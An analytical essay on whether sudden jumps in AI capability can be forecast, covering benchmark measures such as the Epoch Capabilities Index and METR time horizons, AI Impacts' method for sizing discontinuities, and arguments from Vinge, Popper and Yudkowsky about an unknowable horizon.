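# Can jumps in AI capability be forecast?

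## What counts as a jump, and what counts as unforecastable

AI capability forecasting means predicting what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. People have tried it since the field began in the 1950s, but for most of that time they had very little to measure. Now companies train language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, using growing amounts of text and computing power, and researchers test each new model on many sets of tasks. Scores on some of these sets have risen steadily for years, while scores on others stayed near zero and then rose sharply within one or two generations of models.

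Some observers think nobody could have foreseen the sudden rises, and infer that the future of AI is unknowable beyond some point. Others think the rises were foreseeable and that forecasters did their job badly. The disagreement matters in practice. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for a shared measure of progress to inform safety standards across the industry. His counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the proposal, under which developers would adopt common limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit is of little use if a model just below it may have abilities that nobody expected.

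### Measures of AI progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for instance several hundred exam questions marked by the share a model gets right. As models improve, their scores usually trace an S-curve, staying near the floor at first, then climbing, then flattening near the ceiling. Researchers call this flattening saturation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction. Scores hide progress at the floor as well as at the ceiling. For example, the early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable.

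The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, gets round this by putting many benchmarks on a single scale. Two models that have taken the same benchmark can be compared directly, and one model's scores on two benchmarks give their relative difficulty. Enough overlaps of this kind link models that have no test in common. Ho and colleagues use the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

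where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is the logistic function, an S-curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The units are arbitrary. On the published index GPT-5 stands at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its training loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, so lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to the model's size, its data or its computing power ("compute").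 In a common form, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by the same fraction, so developers can estimate a large model's loss from the losses of small ones.

Loss does not fully predict downstream performance, meaning a model's score on actual tasks. Kaplan considers loss a good tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers train the model further on tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. This second stage can make a large difference. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

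The time horizon expresses capability in hours of human work. The evaluation group METR hires skilled professionals to attempt over a hundred software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time humans need. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works. The horizon also averages over uneven abilities. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, yet on tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated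 that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### Measuring the size of a jump

A usable definition of a jump comes from AI Impacts, a research group that collected cases of abrupt progress in ships, bridges, explosives and other technologies. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a discontinuity is abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have led one to expect, and its size is the number of years by which the progress came early:

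size = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the gain would have taken at the past rate of progress, minus the number it actually took. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and has now reached 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If past growth was exponential, the same calculation is done with the logarithms of the values. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred.

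Because of the subtraction at the end, the formula gives zero if a field stands still for a century and then makes up the whole century's progress at once. Sparse or ragged data are a separate problem, because any new point will miss a line that never fitted well. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* therefore uses "robust" only for cases where a researcher judged that the new point clearly left an established trend.

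The ten-year bar is far too high for AI. If time horizons double every seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, a factor of roughly 145,000. To meet that bar, an AI system with a time horizon of one hour would have to be followed overnight by one that handles tasks that would take a person some seventy working years. The absence of such an event is no evidence that AI progress is smooth in any sense that matters to a planner. In a field this fast, it makes more sense to measure jumps in months of progress.

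Whether a change counts as a jump also depends on which curve the analyst extends. Under the usual linear or exponential fits, the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships made several jumps of more than ten years' progress between 1637 and 1876. With a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential, AI Impacts found none. AI measures have the same ambiguity. Ho and colleagues found that one unit on their capability scale multiplies the time horizon by about 40, so a straight line on their scale is an exponential curve in hours. An analyst who extends the hours in a straight line will therefore keep reporting jumps that don't appear when the capability scores are extended the same way.

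### Four things that people call a jump

The series below are invented. Each lists yearly values of some measure of capability, which rises by 2 a year at first.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in level | 10 | 12 | 14 | 40 | 42 | 44 |
| Trend break | 10 | 12 | 14 | 19 | 24 | 29 |
| Smooth trend, with a threshold at 17 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
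| Mere surprise: what happened | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Mere surprise: what people expected | 10 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

In the jump, year 3 brings 26 units of progress, which would have taken 13 years at the old rate. Only one year of progress was expected, so the discontinuity is 12 years. The old rate then resumes, so a forecaster who missed the jump is wrong by a fixed amount from then on and can correct the forecast by restarting it from the new level.

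A trend break is a lasting change in the rate. The first fast year in the table is only a year and a half ahead of the old trend, but a forecast that keeps the old rate becomes more wrong every year. A trend can break without a jump. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, ryan_greenblatt estimated that the doubling time of METR's horizon was around 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and saw no very large jumps along the way.

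With few data points, a change in a trend's slope is easily mistaken for a jump. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to figures that OpenAI had published for its own models. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the newer rate had held for a year, an outsider who saw only the first and last models of that year would have recorded a jump equal to six years of progress at the old rate, while the full record would show only a change in slope. AI Impacts guards against the opposite error, mistaking one lucky point for a new trend, by starting a new trend only at the third fast point. Detecting accelerations sooner can mean more false alarms. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a test detected a doubling of the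 pace of AI progress within two to three months under moderate noise, but it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulated histories with no acceleration.

The threshold row has no irregularities, but it passes 17 between years 3 and 4. If a system becomes good enough to sell, or dangerous, at 17, the consequences may arrive all at once. Benchmarks can also make steady progress look sudden. If a capability rises by exactly half a unit a year, the formula of Ho and colleagues, with a steep benchmark (α = 4), gives successive yearly scores of about 0, 2, 12, 50, 88 and 98%. Anyone who had extended the first three scores in a straight line would count the fourth as a discontinuity of about five years, even though the capability rose at a constant rate.

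In the last pair of rows, there is again nothing unusual in the measure, and the event is surprising only because people expected something else. The excitement around an event doesn't show how far it departed from the trend. For example, AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, turned much of the field towards such networks, but AI Impacts found that it caused no discontinuity of ten years or more in error rates. This is weak evidence of smoothness, because the earlier trend was only two years long.

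### Forecastable from what, how early and how exactly

Whether someone could have forecast an event depends on what they knew, how early they had to forecast it, how precise they had to be, and what baseline they had to beat.

Whether a jump can be forecast depends on what information the forecaster has, as shown by the release of OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Ho and colleagues ran a hindcast, a forecast that uses only the data available at a past date and is then checked against what followed. They extended the trend in capability scores from the start of September 2024 and slightly underestimated the following year's scores, probably because reasoning models spread so quickly. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, on September 12. At the start of that month, someone with only public scores could not have seen the acceleration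 coming, but anyone inside the company who had seen the model's results had a strong hint of it.

Whether a jump counts as forecastable also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks and how precise it needs to be. A forecast for next month can use evidence from models that already exist in a laboratory, while one for ten years ahead has to allow for methods that nobody has invented. Ho and colleagues extended their trend three years and projected a capability score of around 4.4 for October 2028, which converts to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. That forecast is informative for someone who wants to know whether AI will handle week-long tasks by then, but nearly useless for someone who needs to know whether the horizon will be closer to three weeks or thirty.

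A forecast has to beat a baseline, which is a simple rule such as "no change", "the same growth as before" or "as often as in the past". Nearly any forecast of AI progress over the past five years looks very good if the baseline is "no change", but many would not if it were "the same growth as before".

People also conflate predicting that an ability will arrive, when it will arrive, how large the jump will be, and what will follow from it. Success at one carries over poorly to the others. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in AI training algorithms could come as early as 2027, which gives an event and a possible date but no size. A scaling law predicts how much loss will improve, but not which abilities will come with the improvement. Even a correct prediction of size can leave the consequences unclear. METR points out that an eight-hour time horizon would not mean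 AI could do every job, because METR's tasks come mostly from software work, have clear success criteria, and suit a newcomer who knows nothing about the project, whereas most real jobs involve other people and results that a program can't score.

### Three verdicts on a missed jump

When forecasters miss a jump, there are three verdicts one might reach about it, and they call for very different evidence.

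A jump is unforecastable in principle if no method could have beaten the baseline at the stated lead time and precision, whatever data anyone had collected. The claim that AI progress has an unknowable horizon means that everything past a certain point is unforecastable in this sense, with an uninformed guess as the baseline. Because these claims cover all possible methods, a run of failed forecasts supports them only weakly. Stronger evidence would be a reason in the process itself, such as tiny initial differences growing into large ones, together with the failure of hindcasts that use today's best theory. One method that beats the baseline over a fair number of cases would refute such a claim.

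A jump was "unforecastable at the time" if the data or theory needed to forecast it did not yet exist. Evidence for this is a hindcast that fails with the data available then but succeeds once the analyst adds a later measurement or theory. The next such jump may be forecastable, because people can collect the missing data.

"Poorly forecast" means that a simple method applied to the available data would have done better than the forecasts people made. Showing this requires both a record of those forecasts, with dates and probabilities, and a baseline computed from the same information.

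The last two are harder to separate than they look. The ECI did not exist in September 2024, but the benchmark scores behind it largely did, and the statistics involved are old and simple. It seems fair to say that forecasters could have done the arithmetic to forecast from stitched-together benchmarks then, but it is more doubtful that the idea of applying it was available. An analyst can also cheat without noticing, because anyone who knows the outcome can nearly always find some simple rule that would have predicted it. The charge of poor forecasting is convincing only if the rule was in use at the time, or if the same rule, fixed in advance, also does well on many other cases.

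### Calibration, skill and the single surprise

Probabilistic forecasts can be right in two separate ways. They are calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. They have skill if they are more accurate than the baseline.

If AI systems gain six of twenty possible abilities within a year, a baseline that gives each ability a 30% chance, the usual rate in past years, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone predict which six will arrive. A second forecaster gives 50% to ten of the abilities, five of which arrive, and 10% to the other ten, one of which arrives. These forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, but much more informative. The Brier score captures this difference by averaging the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better.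 The baseline scores 0.21 and the second forecaster 0.17, so the forecaster's skill relative to the baseline is 1 − 0.17/0.21, or about 19%. If there is a horizon past which AI progress is unknowable, no method can beat an uninformed guess beyond it. Forecasts might still be calibrated there, because a forecaster who knows nothing can report that uncertainty accurately.

A single missed forecast does little to settle whether AI capability jumped or whether the change could have been forecast. One example is the researcher Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast of METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that AI agents complete half the time, for the end of that year. The best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood at about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 by the year's end. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile around 15 and an 80th around 40,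 as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In February METR estimated the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. By March she no longer found a horizon as low as 24 hours very plausible for the end of the year, and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours.

AI Impacts calculated that, with a doubling time of seven months, Opus 4.6 arrived about six months early. But METR had few tasks of that length, and its 95% interval for the model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the bottom of that range the model was two months behind the trend, and at the top it was almost two years ahead. It is also unclear whether a simple method would have done better than Cotra did in January. Two simple rules were available. The long-run trend gave a lower figure than hers, while a doubling time of four months, which METR's earlier work had suggested for the period since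 2024, would have given nearly 50 hours. The outcome may also be hard to score. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and Cotra's median is above that limit. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

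Suppose the year-end figure is above 40 hours. A calibrated forecaster sees results above her 80th percentile one time in five, so a single such result is about as consistent with good forecasting as with any of the three verdicts. Five in a row would be much stronger evidence against good calibration if the forecasts were independent, because the odds would be about 1 in 3,000, but forecasts about AI seldom are independent. A single trend break can push a whole year's results past their 80th percentiles together, and five misses with one cause are not much more evidence than one. To separate the verdicts, a record has to span different years and different kinds of ability, with every forecast scored against a baseline fixed beforehand.

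## Arguments that AI progress has an unknowable horizon

Failed forecasts alone are weak evidence that AI progress has an unknowable horizon, so people who believe it does argue mostly from principle. Some argue from the nature of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any person. Others argue from the nature of discovery, pioneers' poor record of predicting when their own breakthroughs would come, or the prospect that AI will take over AI research.

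### Vinge's wall

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the claim its best-known form at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, wrote that authors of technically careful science fiction had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". His reasoning has four steps:

1. People will create minds with greater than human intelligence, probably in computers.
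2. Those minds will drive technical progress, which will include building still more intelligent minds.
3. The models of progress that people built before then will stop working.
4. Nobody living before the event can foresee what comes after it.

Vinge predicted the arrival of superhuman intelligence by extending a trend in computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. He wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. If it was never going to arrive, he expected hardware performance to start levelling off in the early 2000s. So even on Vinge's account, people can forecast progress up to the arrival of superhuman intelligence, and can roughly date that arrival.

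The weak step in this argument is the inference from "the old models will fail" to "no model will work". Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes two early critics of that inference. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would shape the world to fit its values, so anyone who knew the values of the people building it could predict a good deal. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics exclude some outcomes however clever the machines are. Predictions like these give a planner little help with the next ten years, but they are still better than an uninformed guess, which is enough to contradict the claim that no model will work.

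Vinge softened his claim in response to critics. In his replies to commentaries that the economist Robin Hanson collected in 1998, he defended a "mild form" of it, that progress in a superhuman world would be less knowable than progress in the past. Hanson had argued that a mind with human-level understanding can grasp higher minds at least in general terms. Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against this, though his intuition still favoured the strong version. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, a mailing-list post, ranked possible futures, putting a very sudden takeoff first and a future with no singularity, because programmers never learn to manage complexity, second. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable".

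Ten years later, Vinge still leaned towards the view that AI progress has an unknowable horizon. In an interview with Orban in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he compared people facing a superintelligence to a goldfish that could not understand the interview happening nearby. But people, unlike goldfish, have theories about minds, computation and economics. Some prediction is possible even without theories, since ants successfully predict some of what humans do, as Finney (1998) noted in the same debate.

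### Whoever could predict a superintelligence would be one

Yudkowsky (2007), an AI safety researcher, sorted writers on the singularity into three schools and named one of them the Event Horizon, after the boundary of a black hole, past which no outside observer can see. Yampolskiy states the thesis as a proof by contradiction:

1. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
2. Suppose that some person could accurately predict its decisions.
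3. That person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. This contradicts the definition, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

Yampolskiy's proof refutes only the supposition that someone can predict all the decisions exactly. People might still predict some of them, or give good odds on them. Yampolskiy accepts this, and writes that unpredictability does not make better-than-random statistical analysis impossible. His result is therefore much weaker than a proof that the horizon is unknowable. It is also doubtful that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as smart as the system. Anyone with a second copy of a deterministic chess program can learn its next move by running the copy first, without understanding chess. However, this only works once the program exists, so it does not help with long-range forecasts.

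Chess also shows how little the outcome depends on the moves. When IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, its developers did not know which move it would choose each turn. They did know it would try to win. The rating system that chess players use turns this kind of knowledge into numbers. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

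expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo rating system, a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 0.91, and a player with an 800-point lead has an expected score of 0.99. The formula uses only the results of earlier games. As an engine gets stronger, a human opponent finds it harder to predict its moves but easier to predict the result.

The comparison has two limits. Chess has fixed rules and a known goal, while a superintelligence acting in the wider world might use facts that nobody else knows to pursue goals that nobody has identified. The formula also compares only players who already have ratings, so it can't be used to predict how highly engines will rate ten years from now. A forecaster has to extend the trend in ratings to do that. The event horizon thesis gives no reason to distrust this method, since a rating summarises the outcomes of games and doesn't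 record the moves.

Yampolskiy also appeals to two results about computation. Rice's theorem shows that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility holds that nobody can work out what some programs will do without running them. Both concern exact behaviour, but Yampolskiy also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes become predictable when described coarsely, without small-scale detail. An average score over several hundred test questions is one such coarse description.

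### Popper on tomorrow's knowledge

The event horizon thesis applies only once machines outthink people. The philosopher Karl Popper had an argument that would apply to any technology at any time. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked "historicism", the belief that history follows laws from which one can work out its next stages, as Marx thought he had done. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, takes the argument from Popper's preface:

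1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore historicism has a misguided aim, and collapses.

These arguments depend almost entirely on the premise that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper reasoned that anyone who knew today what science will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay that quotes Popper at length, gives the internet as an example. If someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of how it would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper also said he had a formal proof that no scientific predictor,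 human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

Popper's argument is convincing about the content of a discovery. A person who described the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2010 would have invented it seven years early. But "the growth of knowledge" can also mean how fast people's tools improve, and the argument doesn't apply to that. The philosophy paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) discusses Moore's law, the observation that hardware capacity doubled about every two years. The semiconductor industry kept the doubling going between 1971 and 2014 by using vastly more labour and money, although its research became eighteen times less productive. Nobody in 1971 could have described the chips of 2014, but someone who extended the doubling would have been roughly right about their capacity.

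A forecaster doesn't need to know how a discovery will be made to predict its date, only what the result would be. "When will an AI system win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad?" was a clear question years before anyone knew how to build such a system.

Popper wrote that his argument refutes historical prediction only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences events, and that economists, for instance, can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. But unknown discoveries can make even a forecast of something measurable wrong. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he couldn't know what people would later learn about growing food and controlling population. A forecast can also change the events it predicts. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx and reform in time to avoid the revolution he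 predicted, and AI developers might likewise slow down because of a prediction that their next system will be dangerous. Popper's logic can't establish how often discoveries or reactions to forecasts disrupt measured trends, which is an empirical question.

### Easy calls and hard calls

In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares distinguish easy calls from hard ones. They think people can know in advance that smarter-than-human AI would be extremely dangerous, though many researchers dispute this. They consider the date of its arrival a hard call and do not attempt it. Their example is the physicist Leo Szilard, the first person to foresee a nuclear chain reaction. In 1939 he wrote a letter warning the United States about nuclear weapons, but he could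 not have added that the first one would be ready for testing in six years.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, had made the case at length. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. The essay denies that any clear sign will tell everyone it is near. The part about timing runs as follows:

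1. Even the people who make a breakthrough often think, shortly beforehand, that it is decades away.
2. The date depends on the best knowledge anywhere in the field, and most forecasters have only average knowledge.
3. People judge how far off a breakthrough is by how hard the problem feels with present tools, and the tools keep improving.
4. Confident predictions of timing are therefore rarely possible more than a year or two ahead.

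Yudkowsky argues that even pioneers can fail to see their own breakthroughs coming. He cites Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away and helped achieve it two years later. He also cites Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky picked these cases because they are striking, so they don't show how often a pioneer said "fifty years" and was right. The Wright story is also uncertain, because the book's supplement gives his estimate as a thousand years, made in a moment of dejection. Both men were judging by whether they could see how to do the thing. That is a poor way to forecast, and there are others, such as extending a measured trend, which neither man did.

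Yudkowsky's point about the best knowledge in the field is stronger. The Wrights and Fermi's team did not publish scores while they worked. AI companies release models that outsiders can test, which reduces the difference between what insiders and outsiders know but doesn't eliminate it, as OpenAI's first reasoning model showed.

Yudkowsky asked how many years earlier a task that one graduate student could now do in a week with neural networks would have been barely possible for the whole research community. The most common answer was five. Researchers who judge progress by how hard their own work feels will miss this improvement in tools. At a conference, he asked a panel of eminent AI researchers, who had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive feat they were confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One was confident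 that systems would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best results then were between 50 and 60%, and within a few months a new method reached 70%. The panellist was still right at that point, so the episode mainly shows that the panel had put little thought into its confident views about the distant future.

Yudkowsky's conclusion is about confident predictions, so these arguments don't establish that the horizon is unknowable. He even suggests that a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years could be enough to act on. He comes closest to the stronger claim when he guesses that, before past breakthroughs, the best forecasters said "could be tomorrow, could be decades" whether the event was decades away or a day away. Such a forecast would give no information about timing, because it stays the same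 as the event approaches.

The date of AGI is also unusually hard to forecast, because nobody knows what score on any existing measure would correspond to AGI. Even a perfect forecast of the Epoch Capabilities Index would not determine the date. It is easier to forecast when METR's time horizon will pass 100 hours, because the threshold is specified, provided that METR can still measure horizons that long.

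Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement also cites forecasts. In 2021, the community on the prediction site Metaculus estimated that the first truly general AI would arrive in 2049. That estimate moved to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 in 2023. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. Poor forecasting explains these misses at least as well as an unknowable date does. Forecasters who expect their next revision to bring the date closer should bring it closer now, so a long series of revisions in one direction suggests they are using evidence badly. Two revisions are too few to show such a pattern. But forecasters can learn to correct errors that all run in one direction, and pure guesswork would be unlikely to produce them.

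### When AI does the research

Vinge's wall depends on an idea that he took from the statistician I. J. Good. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good wrote in the 1960s, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Applied to forecasting, the argument goes like this:

1. Until now, human researchers have set the pace of AI progress.
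2. Once AI systems do the research, the pace will depend on how capable those systems are.
3. Each generation of systems will then build the next one faster, so the old trend will break.
4. Nothing can be said about progress after that.

Critics have mostly attacked the expectation of ever faster progress. Hanson read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster. He objected that progress accelerated enormously over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, while human brains ran at the same speed, and that growth hardly accelerated during the twentieth century, when computers became vastly faster. Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s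 it yielded less than one. If AI research follows the same pattern, better AI researchers may only just make up for harder problems. METR's time horizon has been doubling faster since 2024, but more money or a new training method could also explain that.

Suppose, though, that feedback does take hold. A simple model shows what a forecaster could still say:

rate of progress = A^p

A is capability, starting at 1, and p is how strongly capability speeds up further progress, after allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. Time is in years.

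| Time elapsed | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.31 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |

Three curves start at the same rate but have different values of p. With p = 1, growth is exponential. With p = 0.5, capability keeps rising but its percentage growth slows. With p = 1.5, growth is hyperbolic, and the formula reaches infinity after exactly two years.

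The table contains the pessimists' best argument. After three months the curves differ by only about 3%, so a forecaster would need extremely precise measurements to tell which one AI was following. After 23 months the highest value is more than a hundred times the lowest. A small uncertainty about the strength of the feedback can therefore quickly become a huge uncertainty about capability. But the strength of the feedback is a single number that people can estimate from experiments on how much AI speeds up research, and every new measurement narrows the range.

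The infinity is a fault of the formula, and Vinge said he did not expect anything to become infinite. Some real limit always slows growth first. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model in which hyperbolic growth made the world's population infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, because people began to have fewer children. A trend can speed up or slow down, and the argument from feedback doesn't show which will happen.

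Someone can therefore claim that the trend will bend without claiming that nothing can be forecast. Jordan's *Philosophy and Ideology* (1963), a study of Marxist thought in Poland, attributed the unreliability of trend forecasts to ignorance of the conditions on which the trends depend. Good's argument reduces that ignorance by identifying a condition that will change. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* builds on this by separating three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip designs and chip production respectively. The loops will probably close in that order, and each has longer delays than the one before, because improving software requires only training new models, while improving production requires new factories. If so, an explosion driven by software alone could be faster than one that has to wait for factories. Even someone who accepts the whole feedback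 argument can still forecast the order of events and say what would speed them up or slow them down.

### The version that makes a prediction

People could forecast AI capabilities quite accurately even if several claims in this debate are true: that a superintelligence's moves will surprise everyone, that nobody can describe a discovery in advance, and that progress will become harder to understand. No record of scored forecasts could therefore be evidence against any of these claims.

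The unknowable-horizon claim is testable if it means that, at a stated lead time or level of capability, every forecasting method does no better than an uninformed guess. To test the lead-time version, one would measure the skill of forecasts made three months, one year, three years and ten years ahead, relative to that guess. Skill nearly always declines with lead time, in weather forecasting as much as in AI, but the claim implies that it falls to zero and stays there. Yudkowsky's limit of a year or two is specific enough to test already with data from past years.

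One could test the capability version by holding the lead time fixed, say at six months, and checking whether forecasting skill falls towards zero as systems improve. Vinge places the horizon at superhuman intelligence, so good forecasts about weaker systems can't refute him, although the fact that superhuman chess engines win predictably counts somewhat against him. Defenders of this version have to name the capability level beforehand, or they can raise it every time a forecast succeeds.

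Both sides would also have to agree on what an uninformed guess is. Suppose we know only that an event will happen between one and 125 years from now. Someone who treats every year as equally likely gives it about a 7% chance of happening within ten years, while someone who treats every doubling of the waiting time as equally likely gives it about 48%. The same forecast could look skilful compared with one of these guesses and useless compared with the other.

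## Jumps in past technologies and whether anyone saw them coming

AI's history is short, so it gives little evidence of how often measured trends break. Records of older technologies run for decades or centuries. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts, the research group that measures a jump by how many years early the progress came, searched those records for abrupt changes.

### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

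AI Impacts started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed abruptly. Some came from questions on Facebook and Quora, others from people hoping for a cash bounty or from image searches for graphs with a sudden rise. It then looked for measures that each technology might have changed and for which data existed. For the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from its seeds, one such measure was the weight of cotton a worker could clean in a day. AI Impacts did not get that far with about fifty of the suggestions, or left them unfinished. It also skipped measures that were bound to jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

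At each data point, they estimated the trend up to then. They assumed it was a straight line or an exponential unless the data clearly had another shape, and in doubtful cases they leaned towards the exponential. They calculated the past rate as the average between two chosen data points, not from a line of best fit.

In a field that moves slowly, even a modest gain equals many years of progress at the earlier rate. Superconductors carry electric current without resistance below some temperature. The highest such temperature rose from about 4 kelvin in 1911 to 35 in 1986, an average of 0.41 kelvin a year, so a rise of 58 kelvin in 1987 counts as a jump of 140 years. The George Washington Bridge counts as a jump of 132 years, although its span was only 1.9 times the previous record.

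AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, 39 of them of at least a century. Many of these were departures from trends too irregular for forecasters to rely on. Only 14 were both large and robust (clear departures from an established trend), and ten events produced all 14. The data are rough, but Grace (2020) wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* that she would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three events from the list of ten.

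On average, large robust jumps made up 1.4% of new data points, so someone who extended these trends from one record to the next would seldom have met one. But ignoring the jumps would have meant missing, on average, about 14% of total progress. They occurred on average once every thousand years per trend.

AI Impacts treats these figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies because its researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, and a random sample would probably contain fewer. The figures could also be too low, since the researchers studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period.

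Trends in features that are not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for other trends. Grace also counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. She offers this as a quick observation, but if it holds, a forecaster who has just seen a discontinuity should expect faster progress afterwards.

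Neither of the two AI trends in the collection had a jump equal to ten years' progress, but two trends are too few to generalise from. One was performance in the image-recognition contest that AlexNet won. The other was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, which rose so steadily that a point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stood out.

### Explosives, telegraph cables and warships

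Before nuclear weapons, explosives had improved slowly. Gunpowder released about half as much energy per unit of weight as TNT, and the best explosive of 1942 released a little under twice as much as TNT, so strength had doubled about once every 600 years. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 was about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. That was eleven more doublings, or nearly 7,000 years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* reports that other ways of fitting the trend still give more than 3,000 years. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) reports that by 1960 the best explosive was five million times as strong as TNT.

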